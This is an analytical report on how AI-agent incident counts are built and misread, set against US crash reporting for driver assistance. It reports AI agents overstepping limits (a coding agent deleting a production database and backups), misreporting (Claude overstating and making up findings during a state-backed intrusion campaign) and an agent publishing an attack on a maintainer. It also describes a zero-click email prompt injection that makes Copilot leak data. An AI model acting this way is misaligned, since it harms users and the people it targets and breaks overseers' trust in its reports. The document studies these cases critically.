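Incident counts also depend on how willing people are to report harm, how much they use AI, and how often that use causes harm. Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these factors for cases in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm in conversations with Americans seeking support. Matching entries in the OECD monitor rose from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025. Removing duplicates and general stories about the trend left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025.

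AIID had a different problem, which was that the growth in harm depended on how an analyst counted it. Matching incidents rose sixfold, from 2 to 12, but a language model's estimate of the harms they contained rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025, a factor of at least 5,000. Almost all of the increase in estimated harms came from two records about broad patterns of behaviour.

The researchers then made their own estimate, mainly from figures OpenAI had published about ChatGPT. They estimated that chatbots responded badly in 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, while the total number of these conversations grew from about 4 million to 12 million. The share that went badly therefore fell from roughly 60% to 33%. The estimate is rough because the researchers assumed that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. But a forecaster who saw only the monitor's raw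 count would have reported a nearly tenfold rise in harm, even though the risk per conversation may have fallen by almost half.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* treats data from the organization's incident monitor as a record of media coverage and tracks which themes gain or lose attention. Agents are likely to gain attention, and their use is growing quickly, so reported agent incidents could rise steeply even if each agent became safer.

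### Screening 950 candidates

Wang and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, checked whether records that appear to involve agents really do. They combined all 3,754 records in AIAAIC and AIID as of 17 June 2026 and looked for agents in three ways:

- Product names: they took the names of systems from AIAAIC, checked more than 400 products against their own definition of an agent, and retrieved incidents involving the 98 that met it.
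- Tags: they included every record that the databases had tagged "agentic".
- Titles: they searched for the words "agent" and "bot".

After they removed 29 duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They then read the articles behind each one and excluded 255. In 135 cases the subject was not an agent, a group that includes speculative systems, marketing claims and research findings about systems nobody had deployed. In another 52 the agent had caused no actual failure or harm. In the remaining 68 the harm did not arise between the agent and the people using or encountering it, as in disputes over training data. Two researchers independently screened 50 of the candidates and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.85. (Kappa is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict.)

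The 135 make up 14% of the candidates and are the study's closest thing to a count of false agents. But the published breakdown doesn't separate marketing claims from speculation and laboratory work, so 14% isn't a rate of agent washing. The share of candidates without a real agent could be higher than 14%, because some of the 120 that the team excluded for other reasons may also have lacked one.

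That left 695 incidents. In 453 of them (65%), the system had low autonomy, meaning a user directed the work or took part in each step. In the other 242, the agent took the lead, and people only delegated the task, approved the agent's proposals or observed what it had done.

### Two errors that nearly cancel

Of the search's 950 candidates, 695 were accepted, a precision of 73%. To estimate how many incidents the search had missed, the team checked a random sample of 280 of the 2,775 records it had not selected and found that 23 (8.2%) belonged. At that rate, the unselected records would contain about 228 more incidents, with a 95% confidence interval of about 154 to 334.

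Adding the estimated 228 missed incidents to the 695 found gives a corrected total of about 923, so the search found roughly 75% of the relevant incidents (confidence interval 68% to 82%). The estimate of missed incidents may be slightly high because the team removed duplicates only from the candidates, and an unselected incident that appears in both databases could be counted twice.

The corrected total is only 3% below the original 950 because, by luck, the 255 false candidates and the roughly 228 missed incidents nearly cancel. If journalists started calling every chatbot an agent, false candidates would increase, but missed incidents might not.

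The total also includes incidents with different levels of autonomy. Only 242 of the 950 candidates, about a quarter, were failures of highly autonomous systems. Wang and colleagues do not give autonomy levels for the 23 missed records, but if high autonomy was as common among missed incidents as among those they kept, there would be about 80 more such failures, or roughly 320 in all. On that estimate, counting all 950 candidates as failures of highly autonomous agents would overstate the number of such failures by a factor of three, even though 950 is close to the number of agent incidents under the team's definition.

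Precision and recall here describe the whole search, not how well the word "agent" works as a search term. The team chose the 98 products by checking what they did, so the search could find a real agent sold as an assistant. Searching titles for "bot" can also bring in chatbots that nobody called agents. Only the "agentic" tag and the title word "agent" come close to testing a label, and the published figures combine their results with those from the rest of the search. A search by label alone would have found fewer incidents, though its precision could have been higher or lower.

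The product list may also have favoured AIAAIC, because the names came from that database. The search could easily have missed an AIID incident involving a product that AIAAIC had never listed. It selected 29% of AIAAIC's records but only 21% of AIID's.

### How firm is the line between low and high autonomy?

All these figures depend on a broad definition of an agent. Wang and colleagues define an agent as any AI system that takes in information, reasons with some autonomy and acts toward a user's goals. This covers voice assistants and chatbots, including the Bing chatbot that declared its love for a journalist in 2023. The team included such cases to compare failures at low and high autonomy. Under Bent's definition, which requires lasting changes to the agent's surroundings and planning over several steps, many of the 453 low-autonomy incidents would not count as involving agents.

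The high-autonomy group is also broad. The researchers acknowledge that it includes both systems whose users approve a plan in advance and systems whose users see only a summary afterwards. They would have preferred finer categories, but news reports rarely describe approval settings consistently enough to support them.

Two of the researchers independently coded 139 incidents and agreed almost perfectly on autonomy, with a kappa of 0.95. But coders can agree and still classify incidents oddly. One of the paper's low-autonomy examples is an Amazon Alexa device in Germany that began playing music at full volume at 2 a.m. while its owner was away. He couldn't stop it from his phone, and it played until the police unplugged it, so it is hard to see how he was involved at each step.

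One of the high-autonomy examples is GitHub Copilot, which allegedly reproduced other people's code without credit. A developer decides whether to accept each of Copilot's suggestions, so Feng and colleagues would put it at the bottom of their scale. If the team coded many other incidents this way, the count of 242 could be too high or too low.

Even this rough division shows that the kinds of failure vary with autonomy, a difference that is not visible in the databases. Wang and colleagues sorted the failures into 12 types. In one type, people could see that something was wrong but had no real chance to stop it, and 54 of those 60 incidents involved high autonomy. In another, users came to depend on the system emotionally or for its judgement, and only 5 of those 54 incidents involved high autonomy. A forecaster who pooled all 695 incidents to predict how autonomous agents will fail would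 greatly overestimate emotional dependency and underestimate actions that nobody could stop in time.

That contrast partly reflects differences between old and new systems. The incidents span 2016 to 2026, and the high-autonomy ones come mostly from the later years, when journalists were also interested in different stories. The researchers therefore draw no conclusions about how common each type is in use. They recommend that databases record the autonomy level, the number of actions between the last human input and the harm, whether the agent had to stop for approval, and whether anyone could undo the result.

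### Coding what the system did

Kumar and colleagues built a database with autonomy as a standard field. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, academic demonstrations and legal records, and collected 602 candidates. After they merged duplicates, the database held 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026. Every record needs a source and a supporting word-for-word quotation. Visitors to the live version, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, can filter the records by autonomy.

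The registry has four levels: assistant, approval-gated copilot, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous. The level depends on "authority exercised in the event, not the product's advertised maximum", so a company can't move its product up or down the scale by renaming it. Staufer and colleagues instead rated platforms in their index of agents by the most capable version a customer could easily set up. The same product could be at level 5 in the index and count as an approval-gated copilot in the registry if its user had kept the approval steps on.

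In June 2025, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without anyone clicking on it. The leak happened while a user was asking Copilot for something, and Copilot had no continuing task of its own, although the incident sounds like an agent acting by itself. Kumar and colleagues coded Copilot as an assistant. They coded a bot called Remoteli as fully autonomous because it kept choosing and publishing posts with no human check.

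The registry also separates realized harm, which a real party suffered, from demonstrations of what could go wrong. The Copilot leak counts as a demonstration because the researchers found no documented harm to customers. Only 184 of the 487 records (38%) involve realized harm, so citing the registry as evidence of "487 harmful agent incidents" would overstate the number by a factor of more than 2.5.

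The coding is less well tested than that of Wang and colleagues. One person assigned or settled the initial labels, and a second reviewed all of them but could see the first person's decisions, so there is no measure of how often two people working independently would agree. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources also don't show whether any safeguard worked.

The two studies differ widely on how autonomous "agent incidents" are. In the registry's main analysis, 68% of records involved semi-autonomous or fully autonomous systems, while Wang and colleagues found high autonomy in only 35% of their incidents. The categories don't match exactly, but the choice of records probably explains more of the gap. Kumar and colleagues limited the registry's main analysis to 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted. They set aside cases in which a person acted on an AI's output, which is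 how chatbots usually cause harm. Wang and colleagues kept many such cases.

### Why realized harm rises from 8% to 54%

Among those 336 records, the share involving realized harm is 8% for both assistants and approval-gated copilots, 24% for semi-autonomous systems, and 54% for fully autonomous ones. The registry mixes things that happened with things that researchers showed could happen, so these figures can't show that full autonomy makes an agent almost seven times as likely to cause harm.

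Some records are field events, meaning attacks or attempted attacks by real adversaries, and failures that involved no attacker. The rest are reported vulnerabilities and research demonstrations. In the registry's counts, the two kinds are spread unevenly across the autonomy levels.

| Autonomy in the event | Records | With realized harm | Field events | Field events with realized harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
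| Assistant | 83 | 7 (8%) | 7 (8%) | 6 of 7 |
| Approval-gated | 25 | 2 (8%) | 2 (8%) | 2 of 2 |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 40 (24%) | 52 (31%) | 40 of 52 |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 32 (54%) | 33 (56%) | 30 of 33 |

At every level of autonomy, most field events involve realized harm, while hardly any reported vulnerabilities or demonstrations do. The share of a group's records with realized harm therefore depends almost entirely on what proportion of them are field events. Assistants look safe mainly because security researchers have published many demonstrations of attacks on them. If researchers published another 100 demonstrations, the share of assistant records with realized harm would fall from 8% to 4%, even though no product had become safer.

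The security research site embracethered.com is the main source for 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved realized harm. Excluding them raises the share of records that did involve realized harm from 24% to 31%. Excluding all records from the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

Kumar and colleagues also calculated what share of records would involve realized harm if every autonomy group had the same mix of records. This method, called direct standardization, takes the share with realized harm for each kind of record within a group and weights it by how common that kind is in the whole registry. Using all 487 records, the steep rise disappears, and the adjusted shares are 42% for assistants, 41% for approval-gated copilots, 34% for semi-autonomous systems and 45% for fully autonomous ones.

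Those figures come from a larger set of records than the 8% and 54% do, because they also cover vehicles, robots and people acting on an AI's output. But applying the same weights to the 336 records gives similar results: 35%, 41%, 33% and 43%. None of these percentages is precise. For example, the figure for approval-gated copilots among the 336 records is based on two field events.

The flat pattern doesn't show that autonomy is harmless, either. If fully autonomous agents fail more often in use, more of their records will be field events, and standardization removes that difference along with the effect of researchers' publishing habits. Separating the two effects would require knowing how many systems were running at each level of autonomy and how many of them never appeared in the registry.

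The authors work for a company that sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest they disclose. A headline about harm rising with autonomy would be good for that business, but they argue against this reading of their data and published the counts needed to check it.

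## Crash reports for driver assistance, where the law fixes the levels

The large AI incident collections mostly don't record autonomy, but American crash reports for partly automated cars do. Carmakers must state which kind of automation was engaged, and a federal order defines the kinds. Tesla, which files most of the driver-assistance reports, has sold the systems involved as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". We can therefore compare these product names with legally defined levels.

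### Driver assistance and automated driving

The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) ranks driving automation from level 0, which is none at all, to level 5. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, uses the same definitions. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) spells out the top five levels:

- Level 1: the car helps with steering or with speed, but not both at once.
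- Level 2: the car can handle both at once, but the driver must pay full attention the whole time.
- Level 3: the car does all the driving in some conditions, and a person must take over when it asks.
- Level 4: the car does all the driving in some conditions, and nobody needs to be ready to take over.
- Level 5: the car does all the driving everywhere.

The most important legal boundary is between levels 2 and 3. Level 2 is driver assistance, while levels 3 to 5 are "automated driving systems" (ADS). The person behind the wheel of a level 2 car is still the driver, even if the car goes an hour without needing a correction.

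These levels describe what a system is designed to do, not whether someone in the car is watching the road. A prototype with a safety operator on board still counts as an ADS if its maker intends the finished version to be one. Tesla therefore appears in both categories. Its customers' cars are level 2, but its robotaxis in Austin come under the ADS rules, although the first ones carried human safety monitors. Bloomberg's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) gives their early crash count.

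### Which crashes companies must report

The agency first issued the order in 2021. It applies to the manufacturers, developers and operators it names, but not to drivers or independent dealers. A company that fails to report can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, whereas the AI Incident Database depends on volunteers.

A company must report a sufficiently serious crash if the system was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before it. Even a failed attempt to switch the system on counts. This window keeps a crash in the data when the driver grabs the wheel at the last moment. Tesla's own safety statistics use a window of only five seconds, according to a June letter from Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal (Senator Markey's office, 2026). Tesla's figures would therefore leave out a crash in which the driver took control ten seconds before impact, even though it belongs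 in the federal data.

The threshold for reporting is lower for automated driving:

| | Level 2 driver assistance | ADS (levels 3–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment or airbag deployment | Report | Report |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Report | Report |
| Tow-away with none of the above | No report | Report |
| Only property damage, above $1,000 | No report | Report |
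| Only property damage, $1,000 or less | No report | Report if the ADS vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved |

These rules date from the third amendment, which took effect on 16 June 2025. It introduced the damage threshold for minor ADS crashes and ended most double reporting by companies involved in the same crash. Companies must now report serious crashes within five days and minor ones monthly.

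In May 2026, NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) announced that the agency would keep the order unchanged while planning a rule to make it permanent. The agency rejected a request to drop level 2 from the order, saying level 2 reports had informed many investigations. It also declined to collect reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies.

### Nearly 4,000 crashes that a name could move

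*Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026), an analysis by the agency's staff, counts 1,493 separate ADS crashes from July 2021 to June 2025. For level 2, Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* uses the agency's files to count nearly 4,000 Tesla reports by October 2026, roughly 85% of all carmakers' reports, which implies about 4,700 for the whole industry. Electrek is a trade news site and a sharp critic of Tesla, but anyone can download the files and repeat the count.

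The legal categories prevent the error of counting every Tesla crash as "self-driving" because of the product's name. An analyst who ignored them and added Tesla's 4,000 crashes to the 1,493 would get about 5,500 self-driving crashes, of which only 27% involved an automated driving system. The two counts cover different periods, so the exact share is unreliable, but the error would clearly be large.

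Legally fixed levels prevent mislabeled crash statistics only if companies file their reports correctly. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* acknowledges that under earlier versions of the order, companies sometimes reported level 2 systems as automated driving systems (ADS) and vice versa. The agency is working with them to correct the records. It can do this because it has a definition to check each report against, which nobody has for the word "agent".

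The way cars are operated can also change while their category stays the same. In Wiacek's data, cars with no safety driver accounted for 5% of light-vehicle ADS crashes in 2021 and 89% in the first half of 2025. An analyst who saw only the total would miss this shift.

### Why the counts don't give rates

These data can't show whether level 2 or automated driving has fewer crashes per mile, because companies don't have to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel. Tesla accounts for 85% of level 2 reports, but its crash rate would be better than average if its customers drove more than 85% of the country's level 2 miles and every carmaker reported equally well. Electrek (2026) believes that Tesla's customers drive more of these miles than any other carmaker's. It also found 207 level 2 Tesla crashes in May 2026, a monthly record, but customers may have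 been using the system more.

A carmaker that monitors its cars closely can also look more dangerous than one that doesn't, because it learns of more crashes to report. Some cars send crash data to the manufacturer almost immediately, while other manufacturers may learn of a crash only if the owner complains. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* cites federal investigators' findings on two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other when the investigators called after a month. Ford collected data from its cars, but not for this purpose.

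The different reporting thresholds also rule out a direct comparison. If another driver reverses into a stationary robotaxi and does $1,500 of damage, the crash goes into the ADS file, but the same crash involving a customer's level 2 car goes unreported. Minor collisions like this are common in the ADS data. The ADS vehicle was stationary in about 60% of crashes with the system engaged, and it was the vehicle hit in 97% of same-direction rear-end crashes.

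Those crashes can't simply be excluded as other people's mistakes, because stopping can be the mistake. In Lake Mary, Florida, a lorry hit a Tesla that had stopped in a live motorway lane, killing the Tesla's driver. Electrek matched the crash to a federal report in which Tesla confirmed that driver assistance was engaged. That doesn't prove the system stopped the car, but the system can't be ruled out as a cause just because the car was stationary. NHTSA also accepts that automation can contribute to a crash when the vehicle isn't moving.

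Under the 2025 amendment, many minor crashes in which someone hits a stationary ADS vehicle no longer need to be reported, so the ADS count could fall even if just as many crashes occur. The agency describes the order as an early-warning system for defects, not a way to compare companies, and a few detailed reports can be more useful for finding defects than an accurate crash rate.

### The name is one of the fields a company can hide

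Companies can ask the agency to keep three parts of a crash report confidential: the description of what happened, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the automation version. Tesla withholds all three in nearly all of its reports, according to Electrek, and has withheld the description in 99.9% of them. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost no descriptions.

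The public can see that a Tesla crash involved level 2 automation, but usually not whether the driver was using Autopilot or Full Self-Driving. Researchers need that detail most when they study the effect of product names. The news site Electrek has to guess which system was in use from what the car was doing. When a Model Y hit a pickup while turning left at a junction in Batavia, Illinois, Electrek took the turn as a sign of Full Self-Driving.

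Even with these gaps, the reports include crashes that press-based databases would miss. By 15 October, Electrek had matched nine fatal crashes in the federal files to local news stories, none of which had mentioned driver assistance. Every outlet that covered a motorcyclist's death in Moraine, Ohio, had called the car "a sedan" without identifying it as a Tesla. An editor at the AI Incident Database working from those articles would have had no reason to record the crash. Electrek matched the crashes using details such as time, place and vehicle, so a few matches could be wrong. Also, an engaged system didn't necessarily cause the crash.

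### California's case against two names

California's case against Tesla, unlike the case against Air AI, was about the product names themselves. According to Fox Business' *Tesla dodges California license suspension after dropping misleading 'autopilot' marketing terms*, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, filed accusations in November 2023. The DMV argued that Tesla's cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles when the advertisements ran and still couldn't.

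An administrative law judge agreed that Tesla's marketing of "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" was misleading, and the department adopted the judge's proposed decision in December 2025 (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The judge had recommended suspending Tesla's licence to sell cars in California for 30 days, but the department first gave the company time to change its marketing.

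California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), dated 17 February, announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California and would keep its licences. Tesla had already changed how it used the name "Full Self-Driving". Associated Press' *California regulators decide not to suspend Tesla sales in the state* (2026) notes that references to it now include the word "supervised".

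The name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" partly contradicts itself, but it shows buyers what the driver has to do, which the term "AI agent" never does for a user. The change of name can also mislead researchers. Someone who searches Californian advertisements for the term "Autopilot" will find that it disappeared in early 2026, although the cars on the road were still level 2.

The ruling doesn't measure how many drivers the names misled, or whether those drivers paid less attention as a result. To find out, an experimenter could describe the same level 2 system to several groups, using a different name for each, then ask when they would take their hands off the wheel. This would test only first impressions, since a driver who has used a system for months also knows how often it has worked, and may trust it too much whatever it is called.

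### One system, three classifications

In their re-coding of AI incidents, Wang and colleagues filed five high-autonomy cases under unhealthy dependency. In one, a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot routinely for months had his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds during 37 minutes of his fatal trip.

| Who classifies Autopilot | Classification | What it is based on |
|---|---|---|
| Road safety agency | Level 2 driver assistance | What the system requires of the driver |
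| Tesla, through the name | A car that drives itself, on the reading California found misleading | What buyers take the word to mean |
| Wang and colleagues | High autonomy | What the people involved were doing when it failed |

The first and third classifications can both be right, because the driver was legally responsible for watching the road and the car was doing nearly all the driving. But the third classification doesn't necessarily show that he had stopped paying attention, since someone can watch the road with their hands in their lap. An attentive level 2 driver who never needed to intervene would probably get the same classification, because it includes systems whose users only observe.

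The choice of classification could noticeably change the incident statistics. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) lists Tesla as the most frequent deployer in the AI Incident Database as of May 2024, with 39 of its 657 incidents. Facebook had 36, and the robotaxi company Cruise had 12. If all 39 Tesla incidents were in Wang and colleagues' high-autonomy group, they would make up 16% of its 242 incidents. An analyst who followed the legal levels might remove from that group every Tesla incident that involved driver assistance.

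Agarwal and Nene's ranking doesn't show how many that would be. The database recorded the company that deployed the system but had no field for the system's name, so the 39 could include robots or factory software as well as cars. Neither Tesla's first place in the list nor its 85% of crash reports shows that its products are the most dangerous, because Tesla has a great many cars on the road and journalists like to write about them.

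### What would carry over to software agents

A driver can misuse a level 2 car but can't turn it into a level 4 car by changing a setting. But a user of a software agent like Claude Code can move it several steps up Feng and colleagues' scale in a second by switching on automatic approval, and can move it back just as quickly. A law that gave each agent one fixed level would therefore misdescribe much of the agent's use.

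In its charts, the agency used to sort crashes by whether the vehicle was equipped with an ADS, but it now sorts them by the type of automation engaged at the time. A better reporting rule for agents could likewise require developers to state which approval settings were on when the harm occurred, whatever the product's name or maximum autonomy. Developers could often get this from their logs, and it would still be correct if the user changed the settings the next day.

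The 30-second window would be harder to apply to AI agents. In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, a coding agent made with Cursor deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. In another, an agent from the software company Lovable wrote a faulty access check that let in the people it should have blocked, and the check went into more than 170 apps before anyone noticed. Thirty seconds is long enough to hide several decisions in the first case but far too short for the second. Counting the agent's actions since a person last approved something would work better than counting seconds.

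Deciding which events to report would also be harder. It's clear whether an airbag inflated, and a carmaker can't easily argue that a collision was intended behavior. But a faulty access check may do no visible damage for months, and its developer, its user and the people whose data leaked could disagree about when the incident happened or whether there was one.

Regulators of AI agents could avoid one gap in the car data by collecting exposure along with incidents from the start. In their letter, the senators ask the road agency to require mileage and fleet sizes, five years after the order began. For agents, regulators would collect the number of actions under each approval setting. Requiring those totals from every developer would also remove some of the advantage that Ford's system had over Tesla's, because a company that kept poor records could no longer present a lack of reports as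 a good safety record.

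## Incidents in which the AI's autonomy was disputed

Software agents have no legally defined levels of autonomy like those for cars, so when an agent does something alarming, the first account of how much it did alone tends to come from someone who has only part of the evidence. Five such accounts from 2025 and 2026 drew enough attention that other people checked them, and the checks produced very different results.

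### What "80 to 90%" was a percentage of

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed hackers using Claude Code to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. It counts roughly 30 targets and a handful of successful intrusions, and estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the "tactical work" independently.

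The human operators chose the targets, approved the move from scouting a network to attacking it, authorised the use of stolen credentials, and made the final decision about which data to take. On Feng and colleagues' scale, this made them approvers (level 4), not observers. The report classes these as strategic decisions, so they seem to fall outside the percentage. But it also puts the human part at 10 to 20% of "total effort", which is a broader measure, and it gives no unit for either figure.

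The AI's share of the work depends heavily on the unit used to measure it. In the report's two worked examples, Claude works for one to four hours while a person spends two to ten minutes, and for two to six hours while a person spends five to twenty minutes. If the shortest AI times are paired with the shortest human times, and the longest with the longest, the AI did about 95 to 97% of the work measured by time. Its share would probably be even larger if measured by requests, because at its peak it made several per second, but it would be zero if measured by decisions to escalate.

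Anthropic estimated how the work was split between Claude and people from the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. This is convincing evidence that nobody typed each command, but weaker evidence about what people did elsewhere, since Anthropic sees only what passes through Claude. People probably did some work elsewhere, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting credentials that didn't work, and someone had to check them. Hours of checking on another computer wouldn't appear in Anthropic's records, so its estimate of the human share may be too low.

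Press coverage applied the 80 to 90% figure to more than tactical work. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the AI automated 80 to 90% of the "intrusion lifecycle", and PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* quotes Anthropic's own blog post, which claims 80 to 90% "of the campaign". Both phrases include choosing targets, which people did. AI News kept the word "tactical" and added that people stepped in at four to six decision points per campaign. That count is more useful to a forecaster, who could make the same count for another attack.

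PC Gamer also reports doubts from security specialists such as Dan Tentler. Anthropic's report includes neither the logs nor the calculation behind the company's estimate of 80 to 90%, so outsiders can't test it. More than a year later, the company doesn't appear to have answered its critics in public.

Databases differ in how they record the cyberattack that Anthropic reported. MITRE, a non-profit that keeps a reference database of cyberattacks, describes human operators who used Claude Code agents to automate their work, which puts people in charge. The AI Incident Database's material includes *Anthropic Warns Cyberattack Barriers Have Fallen as AI Capabilities Accelerate* (2025), a cryptocurrency site's article that repeats Anthropic's account and so adds to the number of reports without adding evidence.

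### A ransomware statistic built from group names

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In April 2025, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, an MIT Sloan School of Management working paper by Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, attributed 80.83% of ransomware attacks to "AI-enabled Threat Actors". The paper's subtitle rephrased this as "When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven".

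The paper labels eight criminal groups as AI-enabled and counts all their attacks. The groups' totals add up to exactly the 2,272 attacks it attributes to AI, including 815 by LockBit. The paper reports no check of individual attacks for signs of AI, so if a group had used a chatbot once to write a phishing email, all its attacks would count.

Siegel and colleagues give the denominator as 2,811 recorded ransomware events in 2023 and 2024. But in another of the paper's tables, ten groups' attacks for 2024 alone also add up to exactly 2,811. Play and Medusa, the two groups missing from the list of eight, account for 539 of those attacks. So the 80.83% seems to be the eight groups' share of attacks by all ten, and it isn't evidence about ransomware as a whole. The table's heading calls all ten groups "AI associated", which would have made the share 100%.

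The paper also wrongly presents WannaCry and NotPetya, two programs that spread to computers worldwide in 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks. Both were automated, since they copied themselves from machine to machine by fixed rules, but no AI model directed them.

Security researcher Kevin Beaumont, quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, objected that the people who respond to attacks keep finding the same old ways in, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices. According to Techzine, critics could not tell how the researchers had established that AI was involved at all. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that MIT Sloan withdrew the paper, which it had written with executives of the security company Safe Security. Beaumont's evidence is about how attackers get in, so it doesn't show how often they use AI for other things, such as writing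 to victims. Withdrawing the paper's bad figure did not provide a better estimate.

The incorrect figure is still easy to find. In *When Ransomware Meets AI*, Sivesind (2025) wrote in September that the attacks "were powered by artificial intelligence" and that criminals were deploying agentic systems to run them. Mugglehead also repeated the study's claims, and both articles are still online. Reports turned some connection between a group and AI into an attack that used AI, and then into an attack that an AI agent carried out.

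### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the plotting library Matplotlib, rejected a code change from an account called MJ Rathbun because the project wanted contributions from people. The account, which ran on the agent software OpenClaw, then published a post accusing him of bias and "gatekeeping". Shambaugh said an AI agent had written and published the post autonomously, but 404 Media referred to an "alleged AI agent".

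Shambaugh's posts about the case, collected in the AI Incident Database under the title *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), show that the account was publicly active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. A person could hardly have kept that up, so the activity is good evidence that software was doing the work. But the public record would look the same if an operator had typed "hit back at him" in the seventh hour. Shambaugh accepted that his data did not rule this out.

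The operator came forward anonymously in the middle of the month and called the project a "social experiment", as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports. In a statement that Shambaugh published and the AI Incident Database reproduces, the operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. Most of their messages to the agent were five to ten words long. When it told them about a comment on its work, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". So the agent had been consulting its operator, and the operator told it to stop asking, which raised its autonomy without any change to the software.

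This statement deserves limited weight because the operator is anonymous and has reason to play down their part. Read literally, one sentence means that they told the agent what to say, though they much more likely left out a "not". They also said they had switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing, which means no company could confirm the story from its own logs.

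The origin of the agent's instructions is uncertain. Its personality file contained the line "Don't stand down" and described the agent as a "scientific programming God". The file also included an invitation for the agent to edit it, and the operator didn't know when some of the lines had appeared. Even a complete record of the operator's messages would not show who had made the agent so combative.

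Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that there was no agent. He thinks the answer matters little to most people, since harassment on command and unprompted harassment are both bad. It matters more to a forecaster, because attacks that people order should increase with the number of people who want to harass someone, while unprompted attacks should increase with the number of agents running unsupervised.

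The summary of *Incident 1373* in the AI Incident Database attributes the "autonomous" description to Shambaugh and notes that nobody had identified the operator, whose name is still unknown. The record also lists Moltbook, a social network for agents, as one of the developers, although the operator had said only that the agent spent some time there. Four of the record's six reports are Shambaugh's own posts. Another is the news site Ars Technica's retraction of an article about the story that contained quotations made up by an AI. The database's editors gave that mistake its own incident number, so one rejected code change led to two recorded AI incidents, only one of which is about an agent's actions.

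### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

Moltbook's accounts are supposed to belong to AI agents. In early February 2026 the site claimed 1.5 million agents, and Fortune (2026) soon reported more than 1.6 million. Researchers at the security company Wiz found the site's database open to anyone. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the database listed only 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents.

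Nothing stopped one person from registering millions of agents on the site, and people could also post as agents themselves. Gal Nagli of Wiz, quoted in Fortune (2026), wrote that the site could not check whether an agent was an AI or "just a human with a script", and concluded that the site was largely people running fleets of bots.

The ratio alone doesn't prove that, because one person can own 88 real agents and many registered accounts may never have posted. But it does show that the count of 1.5 million registered agents is a poor measure of exposure. Dividing incidents by that count gives a rate 88 times lower than dividing by owners, and neither rate accounts for how many agents were running.

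*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tries to use the timing of posts to distinguish agents acting on their own from agents prompted by people. An agent that wakes on a timer posts at fairly even intervals, while one prompted by a person tends to post irregularly. By this test, 36.9% of accounts were irregular. A security breach that took the site offline on 31 January provided a check, because operators had to log their agents in again afterwards. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% were irregular, as one would expect if attentive people were running them. The posts that had made Moltbook famous, about AI consciousness, new religions and hostility to humans, came overwhelmingly from accounts with strong signs of human prompting.

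Post timing doesn't distinguish an agent from a script, since a script on a timer posts even more regularly than an agent, and it doesn't show who chose the words. Shambaugh cites a Tsinghua University estimate that people posing as bots produced 54% of activity on the site, and notes that it is unclear whether they wrote the posts or only prompted them. The 54% is a share of activity and the 36.9% is a share of authors, so the two figures need not conflict.

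*When Agents Talk* (2026) applies a much stricter standard and concludes that Moltbook's agents are "not fully autonomous", because people wrote the files that set out the agents' beliefs, personalities and posting rules. Hardly any agent would pass this test, since someone nearly always writes the initial instructions. The share of authors acting autonomously could be anywhere from zero to about 63%, depending on the standard.

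Later research has the same problem. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found an account that posted 6,384 times in 15 days, about once every three and a half minutes, which suggests automation. But the accounts were not all verified as non-human, and the study's conclusions are limited to text that looks agent-like. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) also warns that some content may come from humans imitating agents. Anyone who takes only the main figures from such papers will miss these warnings and treat every account as an agent.

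### The break-in at Hugging Face

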